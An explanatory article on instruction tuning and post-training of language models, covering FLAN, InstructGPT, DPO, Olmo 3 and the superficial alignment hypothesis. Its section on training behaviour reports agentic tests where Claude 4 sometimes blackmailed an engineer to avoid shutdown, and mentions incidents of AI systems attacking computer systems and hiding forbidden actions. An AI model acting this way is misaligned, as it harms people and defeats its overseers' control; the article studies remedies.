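# Instruction tuning and system prompts as a way to steer language models

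## Pretrained models and the ways of adapting them

Instruction tuning is a stage of training that teaches a language model to follow written instructions. Developers start with a model that has already learned to predict text and train it further on pairs of instructions and responses from many different tasks. The model can then follow instructions that were not in those pairs, so anyone can give it a new task by describing it in a sentence or two. Companies that build products on such a model usually write the instructions that apply to every conversation once, in a system prompt, which is text that comes before the conversation and sets the model's role and rules.

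Instruction tuning emerged around 2021. Before then, people got useful work out of a language model either by retraining it for one task or by wording the input so that the answer was its natural continuation. Both methods are still in use, and instruction tuning combines elements of both.

### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a stretch of text, the model computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. In pretraining, the long first phase of a model's training, an algorithm adjusts the model until those probabilities fit an enormous collection of existing text. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the algorithm tries to make this sum small:

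$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A term in the sum is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually followed, and close to zero when it gave a high one. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them, in a large model) that determine what it computes. After each batch of text, the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text.

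OpenAI published GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, in 2020. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens, more than four fifths of them from web pages and most of the rest from books (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). To generate text with such a model, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

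A language model that has been pretrained on raw text but not yet trained to follow instructions is called a base model. It continues documents, and nothing in the sum above rewards answering a request over any other plausible continuation. Suppose someone types "Give me a recipe for lentil soup." On the web, that sentence might be followed by a recipe, or by another request if it appears in a forum thread where people post requests or in a list of exercises for a cookery class. A base model spreads its probability over all of these continuations, so it may well produce "Give me a recipe for bread without yeast" and carry on with more requests.

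OpenAI's customers found that GPT-3 could continue a prompt instead of following the instruction in it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example in which the prompt asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with more requests of the same kind, asking for explanations of gravity, then relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

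### Fine-tuning for a single task

An online shop might want a language model to summarise product reviews, sort complaints by type, and draft replies to customers for staff to check.

The established method in 2020 was task-specific fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of one task. To sort complaints, staff gather several thousand old ones and label each with a category such as late delivery, damaged goods or billing. Training then resumes from the pretrained weights, with the complaint as input and its category as the text to predict. This produces a new set of weights that sorts complaints. To summarize reviews, the shop needs a second dataset, of reviews with human-written summaries, and a second round of training. It needs a third dataset and another round of training to write replies.

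Fine-tuning works well when the data exist. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that the model had to answer without reference documents. T5, a Google model with 11 billion weights, scored 36.6% on it after fine-tuning and some extra pretraining for question answering. GPT-3, with sixteen times as many weights and no fine-tuning, reached 29.9% at best.

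One drawback of fine-tuning is that each new task usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, according to Brown and colleagues. When the shop adds a category, somebody has to label complaints and train the model again. Bosma and Wei (2021), in *Introducing FLAN*, add that the developer must also store a set of weights for each task, which becomes impractical as models grow. A large model trained on a narrow dataset can also learn coincidental patterns in it. If most of the shop's damaged parcels last winter came through one courier, the fine-tuned model may file any complaint that names the courier under damaged goods. Brown and colleagues worried for this reason that high benchmark scores might exaggerate how well fine-tuned models could do the underlying task.

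### Prompting a base model

The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and specify the task only through the input text, or prompt. A zero-shot prompt describes the task without giving examples. A few-shot prompt also includes some solved examples, followed by the new case without its answer. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could process at once.

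To sort complaints, the shop's staff might write out a dozen, each followed by the word "Category" and the right label, then add a new complaint followed by "Category". The most likely continuation is then a label. This requires no training, and adding a category takes only one or two more lines of text.

Wording matters more when the prompt contains no examples. After thirty reviews of a kettle, the most likely continuation is another review, even if the text began with an instruction to summarize them. Staff could avoid this by ending the text with "In short, buyers found that", which makes a summary the natural continuation. Bosma and Wei describe the same technique for film reviews. The prompt quotes the review inside an unfinished sentence, and the model completes the sentence with "positive" or "negative". They note that such prompts need careful engineering to resemble pretraining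 text, and that this is an unintuitive way to work.

Brown and colleagues made the first large-scale measurement of how much the examples matter, using GPT-3. The table shows the percentage of correct answers they reported on four tests. The first three consist of factual questions. In the fourth, LAMBADA, the model must supply the last word of a passage.

| Test | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, one example | GPT-3, many examples | T5, fine-tuned |
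|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 36.6 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 44.7 |
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 60.5 |
| LAMBADA | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | – |

The three GPT-3 columns use the same weights, so the model had the same learned facts available in each. Yet the WebQuestions score nearly triples once the prompt contains examples, while the gain on TriviaQA is much smaller. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of the expected answers, differ greatly from GPT-3's training text, and that the examples let it adapt. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) similarly suggests that GPT-3 is weak without examples because a bare instruction often looks unlike anything in the pretraining data.

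The LAMBADA test illustrates the difficulty. Several words can often sensibly continue a passage, but many of them do not end the sentence. A base model cannot tell that the test requires exactly one closing word, so it gives probability to the others as well. Brown and colleagues recast the test as fill-in-the-blank sentences with the answers after an arrow. Accuracy rose by ten points when the prompt included enough of these examples, but fell when it included only one. They guess that the model needs several examples to recognise the pattern.

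A shop that relied on prompting in 2020 would have had to experiment with each job, and prompting would have failed on some of them. Even with examples, GPT-3 did poorly on parts of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Examples also take up room in every request. Ten labeled complaints are short, but ten sets of reviews with their summaries could exceed GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. Current models accept far longer inputs, though the computer still has to process the examples.

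### Training once, then directing by text

Instruction tuning trains the model's weights, as fine-tuning does, and specifies the task in text, as prompting does. Wei and colleagues described it this way in 2021, with a model called FLAN. Task-specific fine-tuning turns the pretrained weights $\theta$ into separate weights $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$ for the shop's three jobs. Prompting keeps $\theta$ and varies the text. Instruction tuning changes $\theta$ once, into $\theta'$, and then only the text varies between jobs.

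As in ordinary fine-tuning, each training example pairs an input with a desired output. In instruction tuning, however, the examples come from many tasks, and each input contains an instruction in plain language, such as a request to translate a sentence or classify a review. The model can therefore predict the right output better by following the instruction than by assuming any one task. Bosma and Wei describe the aim as making the model more amenable to language tasks in general, whereas ordinary fine-tuning aims to solve a specific one.

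The shop now needs one model and three pieces of text. In the first, staff ask for a two-sentence summary that mentions recurring faults. In the second, they list the complaint categories and ask for the one that fits. In the third, they ask for a polite reply and state the refund policy. When the policy changes, they edit the sentence that states it. They can still add a few solved examples where the description alone gives uneven results.

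This arrangement still requires labelled data, but the model's developer collects them once and every customer benefits. The benefit depends on the training carrying over to tasks the developer never included, which nothing guarantees in advance. Sorting complaints into a kettle shop's categories may well be one of those tasks.

*Aligning language models to follow instructions* describes a different approach, in which OpenAI paid people to write good responses to its customers' prompts and to rank model outputs, then used both to train GPT-3 further. The resulting model, InstructGPT, responded to the moon-landing prompt by explaining that people went to the moon. Developers now commonly start with supervised training on instructions and responses, then train on preferences. All training after pretraining is called post-training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)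 treats basic instruction following as a precondition for most of the later steps, because it is hard for people to rank a model's responses if they don't answer the prompt.

### Base models that have already seen instructions

Textbook definitions clearly separate training on raw text from training on instructions. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, reserves the name "base" for models without any post-training. It allows for a "mid-training" phase at the end of pretraining, but describes the data in that phase as unlabelled text, typically from a particular domain.

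Recent practice is messier, as Olmo 3 shows. The Allen Institute for AI published the model's training data along with the model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then a midtraining phase of 100 billion. About 6% of the midtraining data is instruction data: 5 billion tokens from the Flan collection, a descendant of the 2021 work, and 1.1 billion from a set made for supervised training of chat models. Another 8% or so consists of reasoning traces, which are step-by-step solutions largely written by other language models. The resulting checkpoint is still called Olmo 3 Base.

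The team included the instructions and reasoning traces to prepare the model for post-training, but found that they also improved the base model. In a trial that held the total number of tokens constant, a mix with this data scored higher than a mix without it on every group of base-model tests. The average rose from 48.8 to 50.7, and mathematics from 43.1 to 48.7. The trial added both kinds of data together, so it cannot separate their effects. The reasoning traces probably contributed more to the gain in mathematics, since they raised mathematics scores in a smaller trial that left instructions out. Developers who compete on base-model benchmarks therefore have a reason to include such data.

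Olmo 3 does not seem to be an exception. "Most 'base' releases have some instruction data baked in," according to *Trinity Large*, Arcee AI's account of the 400-billion-weight model it released in January 2026. Arcee gives no count to support this, and it had a product to distinguish from other base models. Alongside its usual base model, it released TrueBase, a checkpoint from 10 trillion tokens into the same run, with no instruction data. Even TrueBase may have been trained on a good deal of machine-written text. Arcee's data supplier generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the full 17-trillion-token dataset, and the two phases after TrueBase used only 7 trillion tokens, too few to hold all of the synthetic text. Outsiders cannot check what most other models were trained on. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses OpenAI's older davinci-002 as its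 main base model partly because nobody can rule out that newer ones, such as Llama and Mistral, were trained on the output of other language models.

Some researchers no longer separate pretraining from instruction tuning. *FineInstructions* (2026) converts web documents into instruction–answer pairs and pretrains models on up to about 300 billion tokens of them. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several European universities, does something similar with synthetic text derived from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Its models answer questions without separate post-training. For comparison, the team trained two models of the same design, each with about 600 million weights, on ordinary documents, one on Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. Neither gave a valid answer to a multiple-choice question until after post-training. These models are very small by current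 standards, but the comparison isolates the effect of the training data. It suggests that models fail to follow instructions because of what they train on, and that next-token prediction itself has little to do with it.

Some newer base models still treat an instruction as text to complete. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows this with a base version of Ministral 3, a model from December 2025. But how strongly a base model behaves this way now depends on its data mix, which the developer may not have disclosed. This complicates comparisons between base and tuned models. The difference between GPT-3 and its tuned successor was a fair measure of what training on instructions could do, but the same comparison for Olmo 3 leaves out whatever the base model had already learned from 6 billion tokens of instruction data.

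## How instruction tuning is done and how far it carries to new tasks

The Olmo 3 team mixed instruction data into its base model's training data and still ran a separate stage of instruction tuning afterwards. The core method of instruction tuning has stayed the same since 2021. A developer collects tasks, phrases them as instructions, puts each instruction and its response into a fixed format, and trains the model to make the responses more probable.

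### Building and scoring a training example

The tasks can come from any source that has good answers, such as a collection of translated sentences or a set of questions with known answers. Someone writes a sentence or two telling the model what to do with an item, and a script inserts each item into that wording. The result is a set of $N$ pairs, each with an instruction $x_i$ and a response $y_i$. Training then minimises

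$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) = \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,t-1})$$

Instruction tuning uses the same objective as pretraining, except that only the response tokens count towards the loss. The model still reads the instruction as context. If the instruction tokens counted too, part of the training would go into predicting how people word requests, which a base model already does more than is useful.

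Wei and colleagues give the example of a request to translate "The dog runs." into French, with "Le chien court." as the response. Suppose the model currently assigns these probabilities to the right tokens, each time seeing the instruction and the correct tokens so far:

| Token to predict | Probability | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Le | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| chien | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| court | 0.5 | 0.69 |
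| full stop | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| end-of-response marker | 0.9 | 0.11 |

The loss for this example is 1.64, and the verb accounts for the largest share. If an update raises the probability of "court" to 0.8, the loss falls to 1.17. Training on the last row teaches the model to stop once it has answered.

One such pair teaches the model a little French. Instruction tuning uses thousands of pairs from dozens of tasks in the hope that the model also learns what they have in common, which is that the response follows the instruction.

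### FLAN

Wei and colleagues designed FLAN to test that hope. They started from LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion weights, and collected 62 existing public datasets. They grouped these into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference. For each dataset they wrote ten templates, so that the training data would word the same task in different ways. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by having the model write a film review instead of labelling one positive or negative.

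In classification tasks, a model that answers in free text can spread its probability over many ways of saying yes, which makes "yes" itself look less likely than it should. The team therefore added the list of permitted answers to the end of each classification prompt. To keep large datasets from dominating small ones, they also capped each dataset at 30,000 examples, and examples beyond the first 3,000 did not make a dataset more likely to be sampled.

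Wei and colleagues counted a task as new only if training had left out the whole cluster of datasets of that kind. Some earlier researchers had called a dataset unseen even when training included others of the same kind. To test natural language inference, Wei and colleagues removed every inference dataset and also the paraphrase datasets, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is so close to judging whether one follows from the other. They therefore had to train a separate model for each cluster they tested.

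When neither model was given solved examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On ten of those, FLAN without examples also beat GPT-3 with them. These counts use the template that scored best for each dataset on a separate set of labelled examples, which someone with a new task would not have. FLAN also scored higher on most datasets than LaMDA-PT, the model it was tuned from. That comparison is fairer because GPT-3 had different pretraining data. In translation, FLAN beat GPT-3 without examples in all six tests but lost to GPT-3 with examples in most of them.

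The training was short. It ran for 30,000 steps with 8,192 tokens in each, or about 246 million tokens. LaMDA-PT's pretraining data came to 2.49 trillion tokens, so instruction tuning added

$$\frac{30{,}000 \times 8{,}192}{2.49 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.01\%$$

The tuning took around 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips. So little training raises the question of whether tuning adds abilities or brings out existing ones. The dispute intensified in 2023, when a model called LIMA did well after training on only a thousand examples.

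Three further experiments narrow down the possible causes of FLAN's gains. In the first, Wei and colleagues held out inference, closed-book questions and commonsense reasoning for testing, then trained on other task clusters, increasing the number from one to seven and adding the largest first. The average score on the held-out tasks rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off at seven. Because the order was fixed, the experiment cannot show which clusters helped most.

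Another experiment removed the instructions from training. One model was trained only on inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." followed by "Le chien court.", and another was trained with the name of the dataset in front of each input. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on held-out clusters. The first model's result is partly an artefact, since the team had to test it with instructions, which were absent from its training. The second model is the better control because the team also tested it with dataset names, the format used in its training. Training on many tasks was evidently not enough without practice in connecting a description with a task.

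The remaining experiment varied the size of the model, and the result surprised the team. Tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for the models with 68 billion and 137 billion weights, but worsened it for those with 8 billion, 2 billion and 422 million. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning some forty tasks had used up the small models' capacity, leaving no room for the general skill.

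The benefit of instruction tuning also depended on the type of task. FLAN improved on LaMDA-PT in only three of seven tests of commonsense reasoning and of working out what a pronoun refers to. In these tests the model has to finish a sentence or paragraph, which a base model does anyway, so an instruction adds almost no new information. FLAN's instructions were also short, typically a single sentence, so the results are weak evidence about whether a model will follow a page of rules, which many system prompts now contain.

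### Small models after all

The finding about small models did not hold in general. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) trained a model named T0 in much the same way, starting from T5. Their main model had 11 billion weights, and a version with 3 billion also improved on held-out tasks. They noted two differences that might explain why their results disagreed with FLAN's. T5's pretraining had included filling in missing stretches of text, which may suit a model of that size better than pure next-token prediction. Their prompts also came from dozens of contributors, so the wording varied more than in ten templates written by one team.

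Google's follow-up, *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022), reported gains for T5 models ranging from 11 billion weights down to 80 million, after tuning on a collection of more than 1,800 tasks. The 80-million-weight model is less than a fifth the size of the smallest model that FLAN's training had harmed, so the capacity explanation cannot hold for every model design and dataset. The small models were still weak in absolute terms after tuning, and they did not match the large ones.

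### Where the instructions come from

FLAN and T0 both recast existing benchmarks as instructions, so the answers don't have to be written from scratch. But this limits the training data to tasks that researchers had found convenient to score, mostly those with short answers that have one correct form.

OpenAI built InstructGPT in 2022 using prompts that its customers had submitted and others that its contractors wrote. More than half of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, while classification and question answering together made up less than a fifth. The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these with supervised learning. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for each prompt in a further set. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model to predict how highly a person would rate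 an answer. Finally, GPT-3 generated new answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted its weights to raise the predicted rating.

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI also tuned the large GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections, and raters preferred InstructGPT to both of the resulting models. This is evidence against using benchmarks recast as instructions to train an assistant. The raters were judging answers to the kind of prompts that OpenAI's customers wrote, so their preference doesn't contradict FLAN's results on held-out benchmarks.

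Developers can avoid paying people to write answers by having a language model write them. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) wrote 175 example tasks, had GPT-3 propose more in the same style and answer them, and removed near-duplicates. This left about 52,000 instructions, which they used to tune GPT-3 itself. Most later developers took the answers from a stronger model than the one they were training.

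Models have since replaced people as judges as well. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes how the Allen Institute built preference data for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The institute sampled answers from a pool of twenty outside models and from early versions of OLMo 2. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well they followed the instruction. The answer with the highest average score became the "chosen" one, and a randomly picked answer from the rest became the "rejected" one.

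With pairs like these a developer can skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains on the pairs themselves. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

$\theta_0$ stands for the weights at the start of this stage, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The bracket compares how much more probable each answer has become since the start, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to that difference. The loss falls when the probability of the chosen answer rises relative to that of the rejected one. Supervised training has no counterpart to the second fraction, because it only shows the model answers to imitate.

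### The Olmo 3 recipe

Olmo 3 shows what these methods look like together in a recent open model. Ettinger and colleagues trained one version, Olmo 3 Think, to write out its reasoning before it answers. For the model with 7 billion weights, the supervised stage used 2,268,468 examples, which divide as follows:

| Kind of example | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 956,835 | 42% |
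| Programming | 669,354 | 30% |
| Instructions with checkable constraints | 358,915 | 16% |
| Multilingual | 98,597 | 4% |
| General chat | 89,854 | 4% |
| Safety | 89,642 | 4% |
| Other | 5,271 | under 1% |

Many prompts appear up to sixteen times, with different answers. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the responses, including the reasoning. When a prompt set a constraint such as a word limit, a program checked each response, and the team kept only those that complied. They also ran some of the code against test cases written by another model.

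The next stage used 200,000 preference pairs. About a tenth of the prompts (19,660) still came from FLAN. The team built these pairs differently from OLMo 2's, partly because few models publish their reasoning, which limited the models that could supply answers. They took the chosen answer from a strong model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion weights, and the rejected one from a version with 0.6 billion.

That choice rests on an odd result. Olmo 3 got worse when Ettinger and colleagues continued supervised training on the strong model's answers, but improved when they trained it on the contrast between those answers and much worse ones. They took this to mean that the model had learned nearly all it could from imitation but could still learn from the difference between good and bad answers.

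The last stage was reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, programming, instruction following and general chat. The model wrote several answers to each prompt. A program checked them where it could, for instance by comparing a result with the known solution, and a language model scored the chat answers. The algorithm then made answers more probable if they scored above their group's average and less probable if they scored below it. If three of eight answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.375. Each right answer is then 0.625 above the average and each wrong one 0.375 below it, and these differences set the size of the adjustment. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so the team dropped such groups from the batch.

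*WildTrace* (2026) used groups of that size when it repeated the stages on the non-reasoning version of the 7-billion-weight model. Supervised training made two passes over the data. Preference training made one pass, with a learning rate (which scales each adjustment to the weights) eighty times smaller, and reinforcement learning ran for 450 steps at that lower rate. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed the Olmo 3 procedure with 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs, but left reinforcement learning for later work.

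Ettinger and colleagues tested the 7-billion-weight Think model after each stage. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | After supervised training | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable constraints) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFBench (less common constraints) | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
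| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 |

Reinforcement learning added most to instruction following here, though people usually associate it with mathematics and code. Preference training had slightly lowered both constraint scores, and reinforcement learning then raised them by 12 and 13 points. The gain in programming had come almost entirely from the preference pairs, and the science score fell. A likely reason is that the reward for instruction following was so direct. A program can count words or look for a forbidden comma, and the model gets credit only if it did what the prompt asked.

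The two constraint tests also give a rough measure of how well the skill transfers to unfamiliar constraints. IFEval uses kinds of constraint that are common in training data, while IFBench deliberately uses uncommon ones. The final model satisfied 88% of the constraints in IFEval and 42% in IFBench. Olmo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion weights and a much longer run of reinforcement learning, reached 93.8% and 68.1%. Its gap between the two tests was smaller, but model size and training length both changed, so these figures can't show which of them narrowed it.

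The other scores are weaker evidence about new tasks than FLAN's score on natural language inference, which came from a model tuned without any inference tasks. Ettinger and colleagues removed training items whose wording overlapped heavily with a test question, but they did not hold out whole types of task. That would have been hard, since over two-thirds of the supervised data was in mathematics, science and code. A high AIME score therefore shows that the model can solve unseen competition problems after training on hundreds of thousands of mathematical examples.

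A smaller experiment in the same work bears more directly on the question of variety. The team trained a model on 100,000 reasoning examples, then trained others with up to 100,000 additional examples of a single kind. Adding instructions with constraints nearly doubled the IFEval score, from 35.7 to 70.4, as expected. It also raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 52.4 to 64.1. The extra data didn't teach subjects like history or law, so the model had probably become better at giving its answer in the form the question required. However, one coding score dropped from 35.4 to 25.0. Variety helps on average, but a new kind of data can make a model worse at other tasks, which developers discover by testing.

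Post-training takes up far more of a project than it did in 2021. The team spent 56 days training the 32-billion-weight Think model, including about nine on post-training. Part of those nine days went into repeating each stage with different settings, so the share is not comparable with FLAN's 0.01% of tokens.

### Training a model how to behave

A developer also wants a model to admit mistakes and refuse to help with crimes in every situation, including ones nobody thought of. For these behaviors, performance on held-out tasks matters more than performance on training tasks.

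Anthropic ran into the problem with its model Claude 4. In fictional tests, the model works as an agent inside a company, reading email and using tools, and can reach its goal or avoid being shut down by acting unethically. In one test it could blackmail an engineer over an affair, and it sometimes did. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of the examples meant to make Claude 4 harmless were chats with a user that involved no tools. They think that the model, in unfamiliar situations, relied on what it had learned in pretraining from dramatic stories about AI. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

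The team first tried the obvious remedy of training on good behaviour in scenarios much like the tests. They generated the scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the model behaved well, and tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Even with training data this close to the tests, the average misbehaviour rate across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

Kutasov and colleagues then changed how they produced the transcripts. They added instructions to the system prompt while the model was writing its answers, for example to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception. They deleted those instructions before training on the answers, so that the model would learn to respond that way without them. The rate fell to about 3%. The model declines to act unethically in both datasets, but it is more likely to explain why in the second, and the team attributes the improvement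 to these explanations.

A third dataset had little in common with the tests. Each example shows a user asking for advice about an ethical dilemma and the model giving a considered answer. The model has no tools and nothing at stake. Three million tokens of this data lowered the rate to about 1%, the same result as 85 million tokens of the improved test-like scenarios. The quality of the answers was decisive, and the unfamiliar setting was not enough by itself. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the team skipped that step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

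Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, followed by brief ordinary chat training. With a large set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These models started from a different point, so the figures aren't directly comparable to those for Sonnet 4. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

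The advice data looked nothing like the blackmail scenario, but the researchers compared many variants of their datasets on the same scenarios, so the tests influenced the choice of data. A broader automated audit is better evidence of how the training carries over to new situations. In that audit, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misbehaviour, ahead of models trained on ten or almost thirty times as much test-like data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, provides similar evidence. Anthropic had trained it on the test-like scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training.

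Even with the better methods, the trained models gave answers closer to the constitution when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Opus 4.5 still showed this difference.

In other work at Anthropic, training generalised less far. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In each case, though, the researchers knew which fault they were looking for and could measure it.

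Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, is less hopeful about alignment training in general. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This was seven months after the same company's *Teaching Claude Why*, and followed incidents in which Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's judgement is based on experience and gives no rate or count, but it is consistent with the weaker half of Kutasov and colleagues' results, in which thousands of correct examples hardly changed what the model did in a very similar scene. Lindsey lists learning to predict how training will shape a model's behaviour as one of the team's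 aims, since developers now mostly find this out by testing afterwards.

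## What instruction tuning adds to a pretrained model

FLAN's tuning was too short for the model to have learned much French or logic from it, so the model must have learned most of those skills in pretraining. Researchers disagree about how far this holds in general. If tuning mostly brings out existing skills, a developer needs only a strong base model and a few good examples, but if it also builds new skills, more data will keep helping.

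Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, continued with George W. Bush and then moved on to other subjects. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, presented the same fact as an answer, giving Bush's name and dates in office and then stopping.

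### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment, their word for the training that turns a base model into an assistant, teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

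"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning LLaMA, a Meta base model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the examples came from the web: highly rated questions and answers from Stack Exchange, how-to articles from wikiHow, and stories from a writing forum on Reddit. The researchers wrote another 200 and took 50 from an existing instruction dataset. The requests varied widely, but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant. The researchers used no preference training or reinforcement learning.

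Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and DaVinci003's in 65%. OpenAI had trained DaVinci003 with human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat a copy of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples.

Further tests supported this conclusion. When Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples, ChatGPT's ratings of the answers' helpfulness stayed flat. Filtering the examples for quality raised the score by half a point on a six-point scale. LIMA was trained only on single exchanges, and 45% of its replies in longer conversations were rated excellent. Adding 30 conversations to the training data raised that to 76% and cut failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty conversations are too few to teach dialogue from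 nothing, which suggests that the model had already learned much of this ability in pretraining.

LIMA's team acknowledged that the model was less dependable than a commercial product. Its training data included only 13 examples of harmful or toxic requests, and it gave unsafe answers to four of ten malicious prompts. A larger problem for the hypothesis is that nearly all the evidence consists of preference ratings. People and language models like clear, friendly answers, so their ratings measure style much better than they measure whether LIMA was right as often as its rivals.

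### Prompting a base model into answering

If tuning only selects a format, a prompt should be able to select it too. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* with URIAL, a method that leaves the weights unchanged. They placed a system prompt and three fixed question–answer pairs before each request to a base model. They wrote the answers in the style of a chat assistant, with an opening that addresses the question, a detailed list of points, and a closing summary with any safety warnings. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat their makers' tuned versions on 1,000 test instructions.

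Lin and colleagues also looked for the individual tokens that tuning changes. They had the tuned chat version of Llama 2 7B write an answer, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals. Words that carried the facts usually ranked first in both models.

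These percentages probably overstate how similar the two models are. At every position, the base model is predicting from the tuned model's own preceding words, and a few words of an answer are often enough to make the rest the natural continuation. Lin and colleagues themselves found that the two models differed most at the start. The percentages also weight every token equally, although a single "cannot" in the first line may determine whether the user gets any help.

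### Training on answers without questions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed parts of the training to find out which ones matter. They first replaced every instruction in LIMA's 1,030 examples with an empty string and trained two base models on the responses alone, a method they call response tuning. Nothing in this data links a response to a request, so training raises only $p(y)$, the probability of a response, rather than $p(y \mid x)$, its probability given the instruction, as ordinary instruction tuning does.

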